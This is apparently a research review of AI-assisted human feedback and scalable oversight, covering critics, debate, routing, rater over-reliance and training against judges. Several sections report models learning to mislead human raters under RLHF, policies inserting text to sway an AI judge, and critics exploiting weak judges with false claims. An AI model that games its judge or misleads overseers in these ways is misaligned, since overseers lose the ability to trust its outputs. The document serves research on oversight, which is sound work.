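*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an Anthropic paper from April 2022, does not focus on honesty because the team already believed that techniques other than pure human feedback might train it more efficiently and effectively. The passage doesn't specify whether those techniques would involve human raters.

OpenAI's plan from August of that year was more specific. Its main direction was recursive reward modeling, and it listed projects in which models helped people evaluate answers by summarizing book chapters, finding quotations on the web or writing critiques. OpenAI also expected its researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing, with AI help, alignment research done by AI systems. This is the clearest early statement that human judges would work with AI assistance, but it comes from a research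 plan that set no date for using the method in OpenAI's products.

According to a reply to the forum question *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, the general idea behind IDA is to use AI systems to strengthen the training signal for other AI systems, and developers would do this to some extent by default. The reply's examples, Constitutional AI and CriticGPT, already existed, so it was partly describing current practice. It did not predict that human raters would remain involved.

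*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that can use IDA on many kinds of tasks by March 2027. In the scenario, early versions of IDA have already worked for years on tasks with clear answers, such as mathematics and coding problems. The wider use becomes possible because OpenBrain's models have become good enough at judging more subjective work, such as the quality of a report. This is IDA in the broad sense, with no human rater. An update in July 2025 moved the scenario's median forecast for a superhuman coder 1.5 years later, so the March 2027 date is not firm either.

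A contributor to another forum discussion expected oversight to provide less of the training signal. Developers would train AI agents mainly on tasks generated from internet data, where the known correct result can serve as the reward. They would then add a little fine-tuning with scalable oversight for tasks that are hard to check, much as they added RLHF after pretraining for chatbots. The resulting agents would train their successors in basically the same way. If this is right, AI-assisted human feedback could be in use and still account for only a small part of what a model learns.

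### Three readings of the prediction

These forecasts differ in how much AI is involved and whether a person still makes the decision. The prediction that AI-assisted feedback should be in use by now can therefore mean at least three things:

| Reading | Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | AI contributes somewhere to the training signal | A frontier model trained partly on AI-written answers, critiques or verdicts | Proof that the whole signal came from unaided people and conventional programs |
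| Middle | Human raters see AI help before they decide | A developer's account of raters using such help, with their ratings then training a frontier model | A developer's statement that its raters work unaided, or that it no longer uses human ratings |
| Strong | Each generation's trained helper supports oversight of the next | A record of helpers passed on in this way through several generations | Evidence that developers do not use trained helpers, or do not carry the process from one generation to the next |

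The weak reading has to exclude reward models trained only on unaided human ratings. They are AI systems too, so if they counted, RLHF would have confirmed the weak reading from the start. Even then, the weak reading is very easy to satisfy and could be true without the developer's knowledge. Dai cites a newspaper story in which Meta ordered 27,000 question-and-answer pairs from a data company and found that many of the answers sounded alike or began with "as an AI language model". Contractors had used ChatGPT to write them. Meta noticed because of the wording, but it would have no such clue if a contractor asked a chatbot which of two answers was better.

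The middle reading is about AI-assisted human feedback, so confirming it requires a case where people rate outputs with AI help and their ratings train a frontier model. A research experiment with a critic doesn't qualify because it doesn't train a frontier model, and an AI judge working alone doesn't qualify because no person gives the ratings. Leading companies do not release full details of their training, so a developer's silence does not show whether it uses the method. One confirmed case would show that the method is practical, but the premises apply to every developer with hard tasks and human raters, so the argument predicts that most of them use it.

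The strong reading comes closest to IDA as Christiano proposed it. It requires a developer to train a helper for oversight, use it to supervise the next model, and train the next helper with the benefit of that supervision. Asking last year's model to comment on the answers of this year's model is only one step of this process. The human rater also has to remain, so a chain of AI judges, each helping to train the next, would fit the broad definition of IDA but not this reading.

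The four original premises give good reason to expect the weak reading to be true. The middle reading also requires the fifth premise, that the person is worth paying for. The strong reading requires each new helper to be better than the last, without too many errors carrying over.

### Predicting use and recommending it

The premises are about what developers are likely to do, so "should" here expresses a prediction. Whether it would be wise for them to use the method is a separate question.

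If developers don't use AI-assisted human feedback, at least one premise may be false, or they may have been slow to act. The reason affects what to recommend. If AI assistance doesn't make raters more accurate, there is little case for using it. If it does, but mainly corrects mistakes that customers never notice, developers may have no commercial reason to pay for it even though the public would benefit. Regulation might then get them to use it.

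Widespread use wouldn't show that the method is wise. Developers could quickly adopt an AI critic that saves raters time, even if it consistently missed one kind of flaw. Their models might then improve on every measure they track while that flaw became more common.

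## Do people judge AI outputs better with AI help?

AI help can make raters more accurate, but in most experiments people with help have done no better than the AI did alone. A developer that can get equally good judgments from a model has little reason to pay for the person as well. It is therefore not enough to compare assisted people with unaided ones. There are four arrangements to consider:

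- A person judges alone.
- An AI model judges alone.
- A person judges with AI help.
- A rule sends each item either to the model or to a person, who may also have help. Researchers call this routing or hybridization.

### Critiques, chatbots and debates

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues asked people to look for flaws in summaries. People who saw a model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who did not. The critiques also exposed flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead. But raters in RLHF choose between answers, and a longer list of flaws helps them only if they can tell which are serious.

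Experiments on harder tasks need some way to establish who is right when the participants cannot. Sandwiching, a design that the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, does this by using a task on which the model is better than the participants but worse than experts:

1. People without expertise use the model to get the best answers they can, with whatever method of oversight the researchers want to test.
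2. They may not consult an expert while they work.
3. Experts, or an answer key based on their knowledge, then show how many answers were right.

The participants represent future overseers of a model that knows more than any person. The experts supply the correct answers, which those overseers would not have.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions on specialist subjects, and questions about long texts that they had too little time to read. They could chat with a language model they knew was unreliable. With this simple help, they did substantially better than either they or the model did alone. The model was much weaker than today's, which left people more room to improve on it.

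Tests of debate have used a similar task, in which judges answer questions about a story they can't read in full. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that judges did no better after reading one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. A second round of arguments didn't help either. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023 with longer debates between people who had read the story. Judges picked the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in a 2024 study. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help.

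Much of this benefit seems to come from hiding the story from the judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reviews the debate studies and reports that judges gain little once they have the same information as the debaters. A model that has read the story can also answer the question without a debate, so a score of 88 percent doesn't show that the judge does better than the AI alone.

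In CriticGPT's best-known result, from the code-review experiment mentioned earlier, a second trainer (OpenAI's word for the contractors) preferred the assisted review to an unaided one more than 60 percent of the time. The figure would have been 50 percent if the help had made no difference, so the advantage is real but moderate.

This figure measures how much one contractor likes another's review. A reward model learns from raters' choices between two programs, and the figure doesn't show how often raters with CriticGPT's help choose the better one. The contractor judging a review may also miss the same bugs as the contractor who wrote it. The figure doesn't compare assisted contractors with CriticGPT alone, either. When McAleese and colleagues made that comparison, the assisted contractors caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did and reported fewer bugs that did not exist.

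### When a pair beats its better member

CriticGPT's result is better than average for a team of people and AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pair did better than the person alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of its two members. Pairs tended to beat both members when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Rating an answer is a decision, and pairs did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

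A likely reason is that the person usually makes the final decision, and someone less accurate than the AI will often overrule it when it is right. The average may not apply to rating chatbots, though. Jain and colleagues point out that much of the research in this field uses stylized tasks, such as predicting people's incomes.

Routing limits the damage by letting the person decide only some of the items. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, set out what it needs in order to work. Compared with using the AI for everything, routing changes accuracy by

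(share of items sent to the person where only the person is right) − (share sent to the person where only the AI is right)

Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 items and a person is right on 70, including 10 that the AI gets wrong. Perfect routing, which uses the person's answer on those 10 items and the AI's on the rest, would get 90 right. Sending items to the person at random would lower accuracy, because only the AI is right on 20 items and only the person is right on 10. If the person's 70 correct answers were all among the AI's 80, even perfect routing would be no better than the AI alone. For the person to help, they must be right on some items that the AI gets wrong, and there must be some way to tell which of them to trust on each item.

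### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues tested routing and AI help together for checking whether a chatbot's statements are true. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The raters were paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. They had passed a general competence test but were not professional fact-checkers. Jain and colleagues counted a rating as correct if it matched the majority verdict of three other raters specially trained in fact-checking.

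The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. In one representative output, it splits a sentence about strawberries into two claims: that they contain vitamin C, and that the amount is a large part of a person's daily need. It then searches the web and quotes one source for the 40 milligrams adults need each day and another for the 58.8 milligrams in 100 grams of strawberries. It explains why each claim holds and rates the whole sentence accurate.

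The researchers ran this process 50 times per sentence, discarded outputs in the wrong format and took the majority verdict of the rest. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid outputs that agreed with the majority. For example, if 22 of 33 valid outputs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 67 percent. This confidence predicted fairly well how often the AI was right.

| Arrangement | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
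|---|---|
| One person alone, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people without help | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Routing, with people who had no help | 89.3% |
| Routing, with people who saw the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

An appendix gives 84.7 percent for the majority vote, still below the AI. In a later round, the raters who had AI help with every sentence were also less accurate than the AI alone.

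Routing sent a sentence to people whenever the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, which happened for 280 sentences (14.6 percent). On these, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, and the majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3 percent of the time. An improvement of 10.8 points on 14.6 percent of the sentences raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points, which accounts for the whole gain. This estimate is slightly too high because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. But routing was also more accurate than the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

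Even perfect raters could not have raised the total much further. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and nobody would have checked about 125 of them because the AI's confidence on those sentences was above the threshold.

### Over-reliance on the AI's verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on sentences where the AI's confidence was low. They compared ten separate groups of about 72 people, one for each kind of help and one that worked unaided. Some groups saw only the AI's search results, or those results and the quotations it had selected as evidence. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict, its confidence or some combination of these. One group saw two opposing outputs, as in a one-round debate.

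Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. The researchers measured it by checking whether raters with help did worse than unaided raters on sentences that the AI had got wrong. These are the results for the 280 low-confidence sentences:

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
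| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The figure of about 45 percent follows from the other two in its row.)

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict agreed with the AI much more often, whether or not it was right. The harm when it was wrong nearly canceled out the benefit when it was right. Showing the verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also led to over-reliance. Raters over-relied on the AI even though the researchers had warned them in several places that it could be misleading and had offered a bonus for accuracy equal to an hour's pay.

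The opposing outputs did not cause over-reliance, but they did not improve accuracy either. It was 64.9 percent, slightly below the unaided group's, though the difference could be due to chance. This was a weak test of debate, because the model had no training in arguing both sides and raters had twice as much text to read as with any other kind of help.

Search results and evidence together were the only kind of help that significantly improved accuracy. A rater who sees a quotation but no verdict still has to decide what it implies, and a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The statistical evidence for this gain is modest. If no kind of help had any effect, a single test would show a difference this large 2.3 percent of the time, but at least one of nine independent tests would do so nearly one time in five.

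The best kind of help also depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right on a share p of the items, the help changes accuracy by

p × (change when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (change when the AI is wrong)

Evidence alone does best on the low-confidence sentences, where p is 0.605. If the changes in the table also applied to all 1,918 sentences, where p is 0.877, evidence alone would raise accuracy by about 7 points, and evidence with the reasoning and verdict would raise it by about 11. A developer who tested both kinds of help on ordinary data might therefore choose the one that causes more over-reliance, then give it to raters on the items where the AI is least reliable.

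Raising accuracy from 67.3 to 73.3 percent makes each rating about 1.8 times as useful, by the rule for random errors in the previous section. Every kind of help slowed raters down, and evidence was among the slower kinds. Evidence would still be worth using if a rating took less than 1.8 times as long, ignoring the cost of running the AI.

This benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. In the last round of experiments, which was open to people who had taken part before, unaided raters scored 82.7 percent on the full set, up from 75.1 percent in the first round, and seeing the evidence no longer made a significant difference. On the low-confidence sentences, raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence, scored 70.0 percent, compared with 74.1 percent for unaided raters.

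Practice may also explain part of the study's best result, 91.3 percent. The raters behind that figure could have taken part in earlier rounds, whereas the unaided raters behind the 89.3 percent were in the first round. In the last round, routing scored 90.3 percent with unaided raters and 90.5 percent with raters who saw the evidence. Most of the lasting gain over the AI's 87.7 percent seems to come from routing and practice, and little from showing raters the evidence.

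### More varied tasks

Fact-checking suits routing unusually well. The AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and the raters could look things up. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach on 1,886 questions from nine sources. Some required graduate-level science or careful reading of a long text, and others asked whether an AI system in a transcript was behaving deceptively. The study used GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited through Prolific.

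Outside one source on which the AI was almost perfect, a majority vote of unaided people was right 49.9 percent of the time and the AI 68.9 percent. The best routing rule reached 69.3 percent, a gain far too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78 percent. The rules identified almost none of these questions, because the AI's confidence was similar whether its answer was right or wrong. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

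Help had more effect on the questions where the AI was least confident. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent when they saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The AI alone scored 37.7 percent. The help raised raters' accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Raters also tended to favor the first answer on the list even when the second was correct.

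Xu and colleagues also tried a form of delegation that resembles IDA with the roles reversed. The model divided each question into subtasks, nearly nine on average, passed those it was unsure about to a person, and then combined the answers. This helped with long texts and web searches but lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because each source had only about 15 questions.

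Delegation did not improve results on deception. Given a conversation in which an AI offers gardening advice, the model created subtasks about gardening, and the people answering them were never asked whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In IDA, the person chooses the subquestions, which should make this mistake less likely. A developer who lets the model choose them to save time would have to check that they cover the original question.

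### Tests on safety-relevant tasks

Shi and colleagues extended this work to 3,957 items from eight datasets, all related to the oversight of AI. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on Prolific. Three people rated each item under each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the group's verdict:

- **No help.** Raters saw only the item.
- **Top-N.** Raters saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The order was random, and the model's confidence was hidden.
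- **Iterative subtask delegation.** Gemini 3 Flash divided the item into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater, who could also change its answers. It then divided unresolved subtasks further or proposed a final answer for the rater to review.

Both models are more recent than the ones in the earlier studies, but neither was its developer's most capable. The researchers also kept only datasets on which a model scored below 70 percent in a preliminary test. For example, they rejected one about finding backdoors in code because the model was already right 95.8 percent of the time. The results therefore describe tasks that are still difficult for models, where people are most likely to help.

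Five of the eight datasets show how much the effect of help varied. The figures are for the items that the researchers set aside for testing:

| Task | No help | Top-N | Subtasks | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two chatbot replies did the user prefer? (Attune) | 46.1% | 50.2% | 44.7% | 53.4% | 48.8% |
| Is an AI's last message deceptive? (Liar's Bench) | 46.9% | 42.0% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 42.6% |
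| Should a household robot carry out this task or refuse? (SafeAgent) | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Factual questions that call for a web search (FACTS) | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Do law or medicine call for treating groups differently? (Diff-Aware) | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% | 84.5% | 72.4% |

AI help nearly doubled accuracy on Diff-Aware, where the models had much more knowledge than the raters. On FACTS, Top-N greatly reduced accuracy. The models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters, so the candidate answers were often wrong.

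Attune is the closest of these tasks to an RLHF comparison, and no arrangement did much better than chance on it. This may be due more to the data than to the judges, because the correct answer was one user's preference and the raters could not see the earlier conversation. On Liar's Bench, every score was below 50 percent on a yes-or-no question, so the transcripts may not contain enough information to answer it.

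Across all 3,957 items, unaided groups were right 62.5 percent of the time and Sonnet 65.3 percent. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 percent of items, so perfect routing, which always uses the correct judgment when either is correct, would have reached 78.0 percent. On the test items, perfect routing would have reached 78.1 to 79.1 percent with either model paired with people, compared with 74.9 percent with Sonnet paired with Gemini. This is the best evidence so far for the premise that a person can correct mistakes that AI judges share.

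But the help made people's mistakes more like the AI's. When Sonnet was wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7 percent of the time, and groups with Top-N only 20.6 percent. Subtask delegation similarly lowered accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong, from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people did better on items that the AI got right. With Top-N, perfect routing could reach only about 72 percent instead of 78, because people could correct fewer of Sonnet's mistakes.

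For example, in one item from Liar's Bench, a user asks which statement about eating disorders fits their demographic group, and the AI picks one that applies only if the user is male. When the user asks what it knows about their gender, the AI replies that it has no such information. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet strongly favored calling the reply truthful, and two of the three raters who saw its candidate answers agreed, even though the correct answer was also on the list. Across the whole dataset, when Sonnet favored a wrong candidate and another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 percent of the time.

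Subtask delegation was meant to keep raters thinking for themselves, but the model often left them little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96 percent of the subtasks in advance, and raters spent most of their effort reviewing its answers.

The loss of independent judgment matters most when the AI is confidently wrong about safety. On household tasks that spelled out the objects and actions involved, unaided people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people would have carried out. With AI help, people became worse at spotting unsafe plans of this kind. Their success rate fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Top-N and 84.9 percent with subtask delegation. Routing by confidence would not have solved the problem, because Sonnet appeared certain on 39 of the unsafe tasks where people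 could have corrected it, giving the same wrong answer all five times it was asked.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. On average, even the best routing rule for each combination was 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the person and the AI. Some did better, and pooling all the test items gives a slightly more favorable picture. The table below compares the four arrangements across the three studies, using group votes for people:

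| Study and AI | People alone | AI alone | People with help | Best routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.6% | 87.7% | Below AI alone | 91.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini | 49.9% | 68.9% | Tested only on low-confidence items | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 67.0% | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | 64.6% | 64.9% | 66.5% | 66.2% |

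The last row is the only one in which people with help did better than the AI alone. In that row, Gemini and the unaided groups were almost equally accurate. This fits the meta-analysis, where human-AI pairs did badly when the AI was clearly better. Where the AI had a large lead, as in the study by Xu and colleagues, neither help nor routing added much.

Differences of one or two points in these experiments should be interpreted with caution. Shi and colleagues recruited raters separately for each condition and could not confirm that assignment was random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Small technical choices also affect the results. At first, their software discarded 25.8 percent of the unaided responses to the cultural knowledge questions because of their formatting, but almost none of the responses from people using subtask delegation, whose screen enforced the right format.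 Until the team corrected it, this error accounted for most of the apparent benefit of subtask delegation.

None of these studies trained a model on the judgments it collected. They measure how accurately people judge a fixed set of items, but not what happens when a model learns to produce answers the judge will approve.

### Where experts disagree

To measure whether help makes raters more accurate, researchers need to know the right answer, but on some questions that matter for safety, even experts disagree about it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practiced together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide, then rated every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and the risk of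 harm.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It is 1 if raters agree perfectly, and values below 0.4 are commonly considered poor. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities. The average of the three psychiatrists' ratings was more reliable, but its highest correlation was only 0.556.

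Agreement was lowest on whether a response made the AI's limitations clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 because they did not explicitly remind the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested seeing a professional. Of the 170 responses that this psychiatrist rated 4, the stricter one rated 163 a 2, and averaging the two scores would give those responses a 3, which represents neither view.

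With only three raters, the study can show that such disagreement exists but not how common it is. It does expose a limit of every experiment that measures accuracy by comparing judgments with a reference answer. If these psychiatrists had used an AI assistant that favored one position on disclaimers, they might have agreed more often only because all three followed it. A researcher who treated the majority verdict as the truth would then have recorded an improvement in accuracy.

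A developer could write a rule about disclaimers, and raters could then be right or wrong about whether a response followed it. It is harder to write a rule for how directly a chatbot should intervene when someone is thinking about suicide. The psychiatrists' ratings of responses to suicidal users were among the furthest apart in the study, and they agreed most about responses to people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

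## Does the help hold up when a model is trained against the judgment?

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers can do much worse once a model trains on its judgments. Training makes the model produce more of whatever the judge approves, including wrong answers that the judge mistakes for right ones. At first, these may be so rare that they barely affect the judge's test score.

### How training finds a judge's errors

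Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly. Of its wrong answers, 99 percent contain ordinary mistakes and 1 percent have a kind of flaw that the judge never notices. The judge accepts 90 percent of the correct answers, 5 percent of those with ordinary mistakes and all of those with the hidden flaw. The judge is then right about 92 percent of the time.

According to the solution to RLHF's penalized objective given earlier, training multiplies the probability of each answer in this mix by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is now the judge's acceptance rate for that kind of answer. A smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point.

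| | Correct answers | Ordinary mistakes | Hidden flaw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49.5% | 0.5% | 92% |
| β = 0.1 | 97% | Under 0.1% | 3% | 88% |
| β = 0.02 | 40% | Under 0.1% | 60% | 36% |
| β = 0.01 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.4% |

Mild optimization against the judge almost eliminates ordinary mistakes. Stronger optimization replaces correct answers with flawed ones, because the judge accepts the flawed ones slightly more often. The same judge then sees mostly the answers it is worst at judging.

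Now suppose the judge gets help that exposes every ordinary mistake. Its accuracy on the original answers would rise from 92 to 94.5 percent, but the model would still end up giving flawed answers under a light penalty. Help that instead exposed the hidden flaw only one time in five would raise accuracy by just 0.1 points. Yet the model would then learn to answer correctly almost every time, even with the lightest penalty in the table, because the judge would accept correct answers more often than flawed ones. A test on fixed outputs would therefore favor the first kind of help, even though the second is better for training.

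Real answers do not fall neatly into three groups, and real training may lead a model to produce flaws that it never produced at the start. Both problems make it harder to predict from a fixed test how well a judge will hold up when a model is trained against it.

### Training on people's approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model can learn through training to exploit human judges in this way. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a puzzle. Forty-five people judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and could write and run their own tests of the programs.

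| Task and source of the reward | Increase in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

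The models barely became more accurate, but their wrong answers became more convincing because the arguments were more consistent, the evidence looked better (though some was invented) and the code was harder to read. The programming reward was modeled on the behavior of participants in a pilot study, who checked each program with only two or three simple tests. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people much less often, which suggests the imperfect reward was the cause.

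The size of this effect is in doubt, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The policy received only a shortened version, which in an estimated 86 to 88 percent of cases lacked the information needed to answer. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could only favor arguments that sounded right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

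Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer policy and let it reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the other two setups or the human study. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment's first author told them that withholding the full passage was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either.

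The finding that people accepted more wrong answers still holds for the models they judged, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The dispute also matters for AI assistance, because a judge without the evidence can reward only persuasiveness. An assistant that supplies the missing evidence may therefore protect training better than one that supplies an opinion.

### A critic in the training loop

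To test whether the help holds up under training, researchers have to keep it in place while the model learns. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained debaters on reading questions, but to improve the judge's verdicts rather than the policy's own answers. Kenton and colleagues measured both the verdicts and the answers in the Google DeepMind debate experiment introduced earlier (August 2026).

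The policy was a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult high-school competition. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of them. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate, in which the policy also plays the critic and the judge reads its critique before voting, with two other ways of training. In plain RLAIF, the same judge votes without a critique. In RLVR, a program checks the final answer. Debate and plain RLAIF used the correct answers only to measure progress, because a developer who had such answers would not need a judge. RLVR served as an approximate upper limit. The table gives the highest accuracy that each method reached on problems held back from training:

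| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain RLAIF | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the gap between plain RLAIF and RLVR:

(74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

This estimate is rough because it rests on three runs of plain RLAIF, four of debate and only one of RLVR. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87 percent probability that debate's peak was higher than plain RLAIF's, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent evidence.

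### Why a steady judge matters more than two points

The difference between the methods grew after accuracy peaked. Under plain RLAIF, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the correct ones:

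MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong answers and FN correct ones. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

For example, suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 65 correct answers and 5 wrong ones has an MCC of 0.76. If training leads it to accept 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, its MCC falls to 0.20. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.96, although the policy still solves the same number of problems. The researchers treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking. MCC fell steadily under plain RLAIF and remained stable for much longer under debate.

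This stability matters because a developer needs the correct answers to know when plain RLAIF has reached its peak of 72.6 percent. Without them, the developer sees only a rising reward and might stop training well after the peak, so comparing peaks favors plain RLAIF. A method that stays near its best level is more useful for research reports or design proposals, which have no answer key.

Under plain RLAIF, the policy also learned to include text that was meant to sway the judge but did not support its answer. One such tactic appeared in about 90 percent of outputs by the time training was 30 percent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 percent. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy trained by debate did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts in its reasoning.

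Flaws in a judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training problems, RLVR's results on new problems dropped considerably, while the reward under plain RLAIF dropped much less. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses tend to be the same across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few tasks on which a judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behavior on many others.

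Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak, partly because the researchers quartered the learning rate to keep the two roles stable. Only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, and the rest trained the critic. The critic isn't needed once training ends, because the developer uses only the policy's first answer.

### A weaker judge and a second chance to reply

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer solve most problems on its own, and under plain RLAIF the policy exploited it even faster. A critique helped, and letting the policy reply to the critique helped more. With both, accuracy nearly matched what the stronger judge had achieved with a critique alone. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, adding the reply did not help.

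The critic easily swayed the weak judge and often made false claims about the solution. Some valid criticisms did reach the judge, mostly when the critic pointed out that the policy had copied something incorrectly. When the policy could reply, it also used forceful language, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Letting the policy reply improved the outcome but did not make the arguments much more honest.

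Instructions about honesty made little difference. The critic learned the same adversarial behavior whether the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against them, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected an answer. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the policy to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and the policy reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers point out that an aim written in a prompt is much easier to remove than one a model has learned.

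### When the critic exploits the judge

These results depend on limiting the critic's visible words, with a limit of between 50 and 150 that varied by run. In preliminary experiments without a limit, its critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Kenton and colleagues. The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its argument to a finished solution, while the policy has to write a solution that will withstand any criticism.

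A word limit removes some of this advantage, but it also restricts legitimate criticism. A subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain. The limit applies only to what the judge sees, so the critic can still reason at length in private. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

In a study run at about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the policy's accuracy rose even as the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results partly to the tasks. The policy in the Wells study, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, could already solve most of the easier problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. But critics learned to exploit judges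 in both studies, and at Google DeepMind this happened without a word limit.

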